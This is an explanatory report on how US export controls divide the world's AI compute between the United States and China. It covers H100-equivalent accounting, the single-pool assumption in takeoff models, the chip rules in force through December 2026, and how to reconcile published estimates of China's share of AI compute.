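# Export controls and the division of world AI compute between the United States and China

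## AI compute, takeoff models and the assumption of a single world pool

AI compute is the processing capacity of chips built for training and running AI models. *AI chips*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, puts the American share of all AI compute since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, including the chips China makes for itself. Since 2022, American export controls have limited the chips and chipmaking machines that Chinese buyers can obtain.

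Forecasters who model the pace of AI progress usually leave out the division of compute between the United States and China. They add up the world's chips and treat the total as available to one developer or research effort, which is the single-pool assumption. Forecasters who drop this assumption have to sort the world's compute into blocs, which are groups of states and firms whose compute is counted together because the same government can allow or refuse its use.

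### The parts of an AI chip and the firms that make them

What Nvidia or Google sells as an AI chip is a package holding several pieces of silicon. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* separates three components:

- The logic die does the arithmetic. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the dies for the leading American designers, on silicon wafers at its 3- to 5-nanometre processes.
- High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another. The stacks sit beside the logic die and feed it data.
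- Advanced packaging joins the logic and the memory on a shared base. TSMC does this work too, with a technique named CoWoS.

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design chips and pay other companies to make them. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, put TSMC's share of its market at about 90% and the South Korean firm SK Hynix's share of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at about 60%. Samsung, also South Korean, and the American firm Micron make HBM too. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines TSMC uses to print its finest circuits. American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research supply much of the other equipment.

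A finished AI chip needs a logic die, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so the scarcest of the three limits output. Dean estimated that AI chips took at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced wafer production in 2023, and expected packaging and HBM to hold back growth through 2027. For Chinese chipmakers, HBM is usually the scarcest.

Governments can control this trade because few firms are in it and a customer that loses one as a supplier cannot soon build a replacement. The firms are also based in countries that work closely with Washington. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools and design software, so American law can restrict even the chips that a Taiwanese firm makes for a Chinese customer. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) reports that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, relied on TSMC for the logic dies of its Ascend chips,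 and on imported HBM, until the United States tightened the controls. But controlling sales does not ensure control over use, because chips can change hands after export and a Chinese firm can rent them over a network without owning any.

### H100-equivalents

Chips differ so much in speed that counting them is a poor way to measure compute. The common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e). A chip's value in H100e is its rated speed at multiplying 8-bit numbers divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise but faster to process.

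The H100's rating is about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Huawei's Ascend 910C has no published 8-bit rating, so You and colleagues roughly double its 16-bit rating of 780 to 800 trillion and use a range of 1,500 to 1,600 trillion. The conversion is then a division:

1,500 ÷ 1,979 = 0.76 and 1,600 ÷ 1,979 = 0.81

A shipment of 100,000 such chips therefore adds 76,000 to 81,000 H100e. By the same method, one of Amazon's Trainium2 chips counts as about two-thirds of an H100e, and one of Google's old TPU v3 chips counts as 0.06 H100e.

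One common mistake is to divide a chip's "sparse" speed by the H100's ordinary rating, which doubles the result. Vendors often advertise the sparse speed, but a chip reaches it only when half the numbers in a calculation are zero. Another common mistake is to combine data series that use different definitions. Dean also counts in H100e but converts by total processing performance, which is speed multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, and leaves out every chip below roughly a quarter of an H100. The two methods agree for most recent chips but may not for older stock.

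H100e measures only arithmetic speed. It leaves out how fast a chip can read its memory, how fast chips can exchange data, and how much of the rated speed software can use. Dean assumes that training runs achieve 40% of the rated speed. A developer who moves from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's has to adapt code written for Nvidia's software, and may get a lower percentage.

H100e is a fair measure of compute for training but only a rough one for other uses, because it leaves out memory and communication between chips. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, yet both count as one H100e. The H20, which Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market, counts as only 0.15, although it reads its memory faster than an H100 does and so serves some models well. Epoch AI's index of inference capacity (the capacity to run trained models) includes both memory and communication between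 chips. On that index, the world's capacity for agentic work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. If the newest chips account for the difference, as seems likely, a bloc without access to them is further behind in running models than its H100e total suggests. A bloc with many H20s, however, may be less far behind on some models than its total suggests.

### How a takeoff model uses compute

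A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the work, including AI research. Tom Davidson built an influential one for a 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which the American funder Open Philanthropy published. Its central quantity is effective compute, or physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a new algorithm halves the operations that a task requires, every existing chip counts double. For the largest training run in the world this gives

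effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

and since the three factors multiply, their growth rates add.

Davidson then relates the size of that run to what AI can do. His best guess is that, with the algorithms of 2020, a run of 10^32 operations would yield AI able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and a run of 10^36 would yield AI able to perform all of them. Takeoff is the time between reaching the first level of ability and reaching the second. The compute gap of four orders of magnitude is very uncertain, and Davidson considers anything from one to eight plausible.

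At each small time step, the model computes the effective compute of the largest training run, derives the share of tasks that AI can perform, and adds that AI labour to the human labour in chip design and software research. More research raises software efficiency and operations per dollar, so the next run is larger. If AI performs half of all research tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles output. With unlimited AI labour on the automated half, output rises about eightfold but no further, because people must still do the remaining tasks.

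In Davidson's best-guess scenario, this feedback shortens takeoff from about 12 years to about 5. Across 10,000 simulations with varied inputs, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, takes over part of Davidson's framework and places it inside a model of the whole economy. Here the feedback runs through money: automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and more research. Software efficiency S improves according to

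growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

where I is spending on software research and θ a constant. A positive φ means that improvements get harder to find as software gets better. A λ below 1 means that extra spending brings diminishing returns, and at the default of 0.14 a doubling of the research budget speeds up software progress by only about 10%. In a divided world λ also governs how much slower a smaller research effort runs.

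In *GATE*, better software raises the value of every chip already installed, while better hardware benefits only those who buy new chips. Old chips drop out at a rate of 0.3 a year, so a bloc that export controls kept from buying new chips, and that could not make its own, would lose about a quarter of its physical compute in a year. It would still gain from any better algorithms that reached it.

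### Where the single pool enters

In Davidson's model the pool comes in with the last factor, the dollars spent. Davidson splits the budget of the largest run into two parts:

spending on the largest run = world spending on AI compute × that run's share of the world's compute

Once investors "wake up" to the value of AI, the share triples each year until it reaches a cap. The other limits are also fractions of world totals, with spending on the largest training run capped at about 1% of world GDP and AI systems doing software research capped at about 20% of global compute. The mathematical summary, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, has a single gross world product, level of software efficiency and "biggest training run".

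The model pools both chips and ideas. In the model, a processor in Shanghai can serve the same project as one in Texas, and an algorithm discovered in either place is immediately in use everywhere.

Assuming a single world pool is reasonable for the largest training run. Davidson expects that run to use around 10% of the world's compute a few years after investors recognise AI's potential, and the American-led bloc could supply that from its own chips. The division between the blocs would start to constrain the run only if its share of world compute approached the bloc's share. This defence does not apply to research, because the 20% of global compute that runs AI researchers includes Chinese chips, which in the model help to improve the leader's software.

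*GATE* goes further, with a single decision-maker, a benevolent social planner, who divides "society's" compute between training and inference to maximise the value of consumption over time. The starting values are world totals, with gross world product at $105 to $115 trillion and compute for running AI systems at 10^28 operations a year. Epoch AI reached the compute figure by dividing estimates of the total capacity of the world's AI hardware by ten. The model also has a single supply chain. Expanding the stock of chips costs more the faster the planner does it, partly because a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to build, and this extra cost depends on growth relative to the whole world's stock. The model therefore cannot represent the steeper extra cost that a Chinese industry would face in expanding from a small base without TSMC or ASML.

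Epoch AI acknowledges part of this problem, listing among GATE's limitations that the model omits market structure and strategic behaviour among AI firms. It warns that assuming a single planner who coordinates all investment may give the wrong pace and pattern of progress. That warning concerns competing companies, but competition between states, one of which can deny chips to the other, departs even further from the assumption of a single planner.

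### The speed of the frontier and the gap behind it

A forecaster who divides the pool wants two quantities. One is the speed of the frontier: how fast the most capable models in the world improve, whoever owns them. The other is the gap between the blocs. Its most useful form is the model lag, the time between a capability appearing in the leading bloc's models and appearing in the other bloc's. If E₁(t) is the effective compute behind the leading bloc's best model at time t, and E₂(t) the same for the other bloc, a simple version of the lag is the value of L that satisfies

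E₂(t) = E₁(t − L)

A single-pool model can approximate the speed of the frontier, with an error that depends on how much of the world's compute the leader lacks. It cannot give the lag between the blocs, because it has only one E for the whole world. For example, two hypothetical worlds could each have 20 million H100e, split 18 million to 2 million in one and evenly in the other. Davidson's model and GATE represent only total compute, so each would give the same forecast for both worlds, although the first has a wide gap between the blocs and the second may have none.

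Running the model for the whole world and multiplying the result by each bloc's share does not help either. The shares change from year to year. Even if they stayed fixed, the gap between the blocs could widen, because the smaller bloc reaches each level of automation later and so its own feedback starts later. Published research and openly released models pass from one bloc to the other and narrow the gap, but the model cannot represent this spillover because it assumes that everybody already has the same software.

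Davidson discusses the gap in the full *Takeoff speeds report*, but not in the model's equations. He argues that a faster takeoff leaves less time for progress to spread around the world, and so probably means fewer actors who matter. He infers this from the speed of progress at the frontier, and the model cannot be used to check it. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, modelled the gap directly. Their model compares competing blocs by how advanced their AI is, how widely they have deployed it and how much hardware and capital they have built up. The researchers use it to study when the blocs converge and when one pulls ahead permanently.

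The choice of model also affects what export controls appear to do. *GATE* lets users tax hardware or cap the size of training runs, but these measures apply to the whole world, so a user who modeled export controls this way would find that they slow the frontier. Actual export controls restrict only one bloc's purchases. Some of the chips that Chinese firms cannot buy go to American firms instead, so the gap between the two countries grows and the frontier may not slow at all.

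## What the export rules let each side buy, as of December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes most of the American controls on AI chips. Its rules usually require the seller to get a licence rather than ban the sale outright, so their effect depends on how BIS reviews applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses nearly all of them, while under "case-by-case review" it may approve some. Most of the rules cover Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, which are under an American arms embargo. China, including Hong Kong, is the only country in the group with a large AI industry.

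Export limits on finished chips and on using chips over a network can change Chinese firms' compute within months. Limits on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chipmaking machines work more slowly because they reduce what Chinese factories can produce in later years. American companies need no licence to buy chips for use at home, so the rules affect them mainly in third countries.

### The controls of 2019 to 2025

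The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* dates the American effort to tighten chip controls to 2018. The first big restriction came in 2019, when the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld the licence ASML needed to ship an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine to China. Since then, Chinese factories have had to print their finest circuits with older equipment.

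In October 2022 BIS restricted finished chips and the machines for making them. A chip needed a licence for export to China if its arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips both passed a threshold. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower links than the H100 but the same 8-bit speed, so it counts as one H100e.

BIS closed that gap a year later. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in effect from 17 November 2023, revised the chip controls, and a companion rule did the same for machines. The test for chips now rested on total processing performance (TPP), or speed times bit length. For the H100 this gives

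1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, or about 0.3 H100e, and a lower one applies to chips with high performance relative to their die area. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay below both.

The controls of December 2024 added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the control list under a new heading, with the aim of delaying both advanced AI in China and a Chinese chip industry, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes. The same package, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), extended American authority over goods that foreign factories make with American technology, which matters because most HBM comes from South Korean firms. The HBM control applies to memory that a Chinese firm would buy for its own chips. Memory already mounted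 beside a processor falls under the rules for the finished chip, so HBM still enters China with every H20 or H200.

The broadest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), hardly took effect. Known as the AI Diffusion Rule, it divided the world into three tiers and added a control on the weights of some advanced models. Each middle-tier country got a quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance), which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A country could double its quota through an agreement with the US government. BIS published the rule in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, and announced in May that it would not enforce it, so counts that still apply these quotas to third countries use limits that were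 never in force.

In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped sales. In July the department said it would grant licences after all. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25%.

### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

BIS turned that announcement into regulation with Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule limits finished chips. It moves exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if a chip meets two technical conditions:

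- Its TPP is below 21,000, which is about 1.33 H100e.
- Its total memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can exchange data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

The H200 qualifies easily, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H200, has a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000, so it exceeds both limits and stays under the presumption of denial.

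The exporter must also certify that the chip was on sale in the United States when the rule came out, that exports to China will not delay any American customer's order for any of the exporter's advanced chips, and that they will not take factory capacity away from chips of similar or better quality for American users. Read literally, the last two conditions are hard to meet when packaging and HBM are scarce, since TSMC makes the H200 and its successors on closely related processes.

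The rule also sets a ceiling on quantity. The total TPP of a product that goes to China may not exceed half of the total that has gone to customers in the United States since the product's launch. If Nvidia had shipped a hypothetical one million H200s to American customers, the ceiling would be

1,000,000 × 0.5 = 500,000 chips, or 500,000 H100e

The ceiling is cumulative. It rises only while Americans go on buying the same model, and they tend to move to newer ones.

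An independent American laboratory must also carry out tests in the United States on a sample from every shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a list of intended remote users from China and seven other countries. A cloud company that receives the chips needs BIS's approval to transfer model weights trained on them to users not disclosed in the application. BIS expected these rules to add about 100 licence applications a year.

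The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Shipments from a third country to China and sales to Chinese companies' operations elsewhere remain under a presumption of denial. An internet company in Shanghai might therefore get a licence for H200s at home while its subsidiary in Malaysia could not.

### Chinese subsidiaries abroad and the May 2026 guidance

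The licence requirement for those subsidiaries dates from November 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most advanced chips into a new worldwide licensing system, which BIS then declined to enforce. Exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirms that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the company's data centre is located. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) interprets the guidance to mean that the suspension never covered such sales.

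The guidance limited finished chips according to who owned them. It had little effect on chips already in place, because genuine data-centre operators could keep using and servicing them "until further notice". It also did not restrict renting, so a Chinese firm that could not buy chips for a site in Johor could still lease time on chips that a Malaysian or American company owned there.

### The November 2026 rule

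BIS itself had allowed this kind of renting. It advised in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export, and repeated the view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre could therefore serve customers to whom nobody could legally ship the chips, as long as it sent them no hardware, code or controlled technology.

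The new rule narrows that freedom considerably. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released it on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The official text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "AI" throughout, in line with a presidential order. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is unusual for a BIS rule.

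#### Use over a network

Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them abroad, now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies a "significant" amount of compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP. In H100e this is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

That is small compared with the largest American training clusters, which hold hundreds of thousands of H100e, but it is enough to train a large language model. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s to train its V3 model, which it released in December 2024. A firm with 758 of those chips could repeat the run in about five months.

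An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting its chips among several buildings, because BIS adds together the chips in "linked data centers" that share work over a network. Separate operators with no such link appear to count separately, so a Chinese firm could perhaps rent 700 H100e from each of ten unconnected suppliers. This capacity would be awkward for training one large model but quite usable for running many copies of a trained model.

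The control also applies after delivery. An operator that bought chips for local customers needs a licence if it later starts serving Chinese ones, even if it had no part in the original export. Morrison Foerster adds that the usual exemption for foreign goods with a small share of American content does not apply.

Several features make the control weaker than a ban on renting:

- BIS reviews applications case by case. A Chinese company abroad that wants to own the same chips faces a presumption of denial.
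- "Commercial recommender systems", which choose what users see on shopping and social media sites, need no licence. The same chips can also train language models, so much depends on what the operator knows about its customer's work.
- The requirement depends on an export or a transfer abroad, and the official summary speaks of "overseas data centers". Chips that never leave the United States therefore seem to fall outside it, even if a Chinese firm rents them.

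Operators who already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those who carry on without one "face future export restrictions", so they could be blocked from buying more chips, but they are not clearly required to switch off the ones they have. Rented compute will therefore probably shrink over time rather than fall to zero on the day of the deadline.

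The rule also makes assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments for Chinese customers, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". The opinions of 2009 and 2014 favour the operators. If BIS's reading prevails, however, some operators could face penalties for services they had considered lawful, and might leave the business before the deadline.

#### Chips for five third countries

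A US rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted to unauthorised users. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to this list after consulting other officials. The rule also restores the older licence requirements for several other groups of countries, including those in the Gulf.

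Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in the five new countries, provided that the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore keep filling a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The rule's main effect on the American side of the count is to shift growth in Southeast Asia towards companies that Washington can supervise directly, though the region's total compute may hardly change.

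Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the American control system. This threat may matter as much as the licences, because BIS has few inspectors abroad and depends on local authorities to find diverted chips.

#### Chip designers who use foreign factories

After Huawei obtained logic dies from TSMC through another Chinese company, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Under that rule, BIS presumes that any logic chip made on a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or finer is a controlled AI chip. The factory needs a licence to deliver the chip unless it can overcome the presumption.

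The Korean news report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes the three ways of doing so. The designer could be one that the US government had approved or authorised. The factory could verify for itself that the chip was harmless. Or one of 24 approved packaging companies, six of them Korean, could confirm that the finished chip had fewer transistors than a set limit, normally 30 billion.

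The November rule leaves only the approved or authorised designer route if the company that designed the chip, or its ultimate parent, is in China, certain other restricted countries or any of the five new ones. According to 이, the rule is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia that split an AI processor into pieces, each below the transistor limit, and order them from factories in Taiwan or South Korea.

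This part of the rule limits production, so it affects China's compute with a delay. It also covers chips that aren't for AI. A phone or car chip that a Chinese company designs for one of TSMC's finer processes falls under the same presumption, however few transistors it has.

#### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. It keeps the worldwide reach of the control on chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Morrison Foerster calls this a major development. Without that reach, TSMC could have argued that chips made in Taiwan for a buyer in a third country were outside BIS's jurisdiction.

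### Chinese limits and Nvidia's halt

An American licence is not enough to bring a chip into China, because the Chinese government also restricts purchases. It cites security, but it also wants to keep a market for Huawei and other domestic makers. In the summer of 2025 regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and discouraged companies from ordering it. In September the internet regulator told large firms, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had slowed down for China. When the United States changed its rules to allow H200 exports in January 2026, Chinese customs officials first blocked the chip, and the government then approved a limited number for a few large companies.

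These limits still allowed some sales. In Nvidia's third quarter, the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

On the same earnings call, on 17 November, interim chief executive Colette Kress told analysts that Nvidia's forecast contained no further licensed Hopper sales to China. Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips although it still had American approval, as *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) also reported. Harvey Jones, the new chair, spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace". Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting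 Nvidia chips.

The halt is a company's decision and the January rule remains in force, so Nvidia could start shipping again without any change in the law. In the meantime, AMD could apply to sell the MI325X, which BIS names as a qualifying chip.

### Diplomacy and Congress

The November rule came out in the week Trump was planning to visit China. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) described divisions within the administration over chip sales and officials preparing for a Chinese response. BIS still put the rule into force that week. The rule is interim, with public comments open until 19 January 2027, so the threshold and the treatment of linked data centres could change.

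Members of Congress have mostly pressed for tighter controls. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as an important step (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). In January 2026 the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would give BIS explicit power to control access to chips over a network. This would be a firmer basis for controls than the present rule has, because that rule has to work through exports and transfers. The bill could also cover rentals inside the United States. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which a House committee approved the same month, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales.

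Bills not enacted by 3 January 2027 lapse with the current Congress. A forecaster should treat them as possible future changes and leave them out of a count for 2026.

### The rules as inputs to a count

| Channel | Legal status in December 2026 | Last change |
|---|---|---|
| H200-class and slower controlled chips, from the United States to users in China | Case-by-case review, with a ceiling of half of US shipments; Nvidia has stopped selling | January 2026; Nvidia's halt, November 2026 |
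| Faster chips, such as the B200, to China | Presumption of denial | Left in place in January 2026 |
| Controlled chips to Chinese companies' sites abroad | Presumption of denial | Guidance, May 2026 |
| Advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence required; US-headquartered companies exempt, with reports | November 2026 |
| Chinese firms' use of chips in overseas data centres, above about 758 H100e | Case-by-case review; existing services have until 17 February 2027 | November 2026 |
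| The same use below the threshold, or for recommender systems | No licence under the remote-access control | November 2026 |
| Advanced logic chips that foreign factories make for Chinese designers | Licence required unless the designer is approved or authorised | November 2026 |
| HBM to China | Licence required | December 2024 |
| Chipmaking machines to China | No extreme-ultraviolet machines; licences for other advanced equipment | December 2024 |

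The commonest error in using such a table is to read a permission as a shipment. A licence sets only one of several limits, and the smallest of them decides how many chips arrive:

chips delivered = the smallest of (what BIS licenses, what the Chinese government admits, what the seller will ship, what buyers order)

Suppose the United States allows up to 500,000 H200s to be sold to China, the Chinese government allows in 200,000, and buyers want 300,000. A forecaster who looks only at the American rule would add 500,000 H100e to China's compute, while one who also checks the Chinese limit would add 200,000. With Nvidia's halt in place, the correct number to add for new licensed H200s is zero.

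Banned chips can still reach China through smuggling, so China may have B200s even though they have no realistic legal route into the country.

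## Deciding which compute counts as American or Chinese

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, rents a cluster of AI chips in Johor, Malaysia, from the American company Oracle. A forecaster could count those chips as Malaysian by location, American by ownership or Chinese by use. Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to about 15%. Different definitions explain part of that range, and gaps in the data explain much of the rest.

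### Location, ownership and use

Counting compute by location is useful for questions about physical control. A government can seize the chips on its territory or cut off their power, whoever owns them. Some military uses also need the hardware nearby. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, gives autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions as examples.

Counting by ownership assigns each chip to the country where its owner has its headquarters, so a data centre that Microsoft owns in Europe counts as American. This method suits questions about a crisis, because the owner decides which customers to serve and its home government can order it to drop some of them.

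For research progress, compute should be counted by who uses it, because the company that runs the experiments gets the better model even if it owns no chips. The Carnegie Endowment considers rented compute more than sufficient for training frontier models. It reports that Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company in December 2025 for access to 15,000 B200s. At about 2.3 H100 equivalents each, those chips add about 34,000 H100 equivalents to China's compute when counted by use, but none when counted by location or ownership.

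A takeoff model needs compute counted by who uses it, which is also the hardest count to observe. Customs officials record chips that cross a border and Nvidia reports its revenue, but rental contracts are mostly private. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that the newsletter ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

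The definitions also differ on who could stop ByteDance from using the cluster in Johor. Malaysia could seize the chips, and Washington could order Oracle to end the contract, but Beijing could prevent neither. Rented compute raises Chinese research output only while other governments permit it, so a forecaster should count it separately.

### Why the published shares differ

Epoch AI has built a dataset for each definition. Its chip-imports data, last updated on 12 November 2026 according to *Geopolitics of AI*, sort chips by location. An older database of large clusters, introduced in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), also sorts by location. Epoch AI's chip-owners data, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), sort chips by owner. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of use, but for leading AI developers rather than for countries. ChinaTalk's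 count comes closest to a national figure for use.

| China's share | Assigned by | Date | Coverage | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% | Location | 2022 to 2026, cumulative | Imported chips and chips made in China | Customs records and production data |
| Just over 5% | Ownership | End of 2025 | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought through official channels | Vendors' revenue and analysts' estimates |
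| 15% | Location | May 2025 | Large clusters that researchers could identify | Public evidence, cluster by cluster |
| About 14% | Use | About the end of 2025 | Lawful, smuggled, Chinese-made and rented chips | Addition of separate estimates |

The imports method works because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, as the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains. Customs records can therefore trace most of the world's supply from one place. Chips that China makes for itself need separate production estimates. The same report puts China at 18% of the world's AI chips by number but 10% by compute, which implies that the average chip in China is about half as fast as the average elsewhere.

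The ownership figure is based on sales. Epoch AI counts as Chinese all of Huawei's Ascend chips, the chips that Nvidia and AMD designed for the Chinese market, and 10% to 20% of Nvidia's A100 sales from before the first controls. "China" means companies based in mainland China, not the Chinese state. Epoch AI's methodology gives a median estimate of 400,000 H100e for Nvidia's official sales to China since 2022. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, puts Huawei's chips at about 700,000 H100e and AMD's chips for China at about 20,000. These add up to 1.12 million H100e, or 5.6% of a world total of 20 million, which is consistent with "just over 5%".

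Smuggling explains more of the gap between 5% and 10% than the difference between owning chips and hosting them does. Epoch AI thinks that most chips that Chinese companies own are in China, so counts by owner and by location should nearly agree. Smuggled chips are in China and have Chinese owners, so they belong in both counts, but the 5% excludes them. The customs data probably capture at least some of them. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that Chinese officials recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian officials recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

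The 15% figure covers known clusters rather than all chips. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the database's Chinese entries as lower bounds because little information about Chinese systems is public. The database also lacks many clusters elsewhere, so China's share could still be below 15%. The figure is also the oldest of the four. The world's stock of AI compute doubles about every seven months, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, so by the end of 2025 about half of it was newer than the 15% figure.

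### A reconciliation for the end of 2025

A single calculation can bring most of these figures together:

China's share = (lawful + smuggled + rented) ÷ world total

Without rented compute, the central values in millions of H100e give

(1.2 + 0.66) ÷ 21 = 8.9%

This is China's share by location or by ownership once smuggled chips are in the count, and it is close to the 10% from customs data. For China's share by use, the forecaster adds rented compute. The published bounds are 0.67 million and 9 million:

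(1.2 + 0.66 + 0.67) ÷ 21 = 12%

(1.2 + 0.66 + 9) ÷ 21 = 52%

Each input needs a check before anyone relies on the result.

The figure of 1.2 million H100e for lawful chips comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which puts alleged smuggling at nearly 300,000 H100e, or a quarter of the compute that China made or lawfully imported. The Nvidia, Huawei and AMD chips above add up to 1.12 million. ChinaTalk's total is higher, at 1.36 million, mainly because it includes about 200,000 H100e from smaller Chinese designers such as Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin. A range of 1.1 to 1.4 million covers all three estimates.

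Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million, from simulations based on indictments and press investigations. ChinaTalk's median is 452,000. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, which would be roughly 1 to 1.3 million H100e at the power needs Epoch AI gives for American data centres. This estimate dates from December 2026 and probably includes chips that arrived during 2026, so it does not replace the figure for the end of 2025.

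Epoch AI's figures imply a world total of about 21 million H100e, the midpoint of two estimates. Epoch AI puts Google's 5 million H100e at about a quarter of the world's compute, which implies 20 million, and 660,000 smuggled H100e at about 3%, which implies 22 million. Both percentages are rounded. The total leaves out chips from many small designers, and the data start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others. It also counts chips when the vendor books the revenue, which can be months before a data centre switches them on.

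Both bounds on the compute China rents come from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026). The lower bound is the sum of the rentals that journalists and companies have reported. The upper bound is all the compute that cloud companies worldwide could have had available to rent out after serving American AI labs. The calculation allows for data centres that opened as late as May 2026, so the bounds do not describe the end of 2025 exactly.

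Varying one input at a time shows how much each matters:

| Input | Range, in millions of H100e | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| World total | 20 to 22 | 8.5% to 9.3% |
| Lawful chips | 1.1 to 1.4 | 8.4% to 9.8% |
| Smuggled chips | 0.29 to 1.6 | 7.1% to 13.3% |
| Rented compute | 0.67 to 9 | 12% to 52% |

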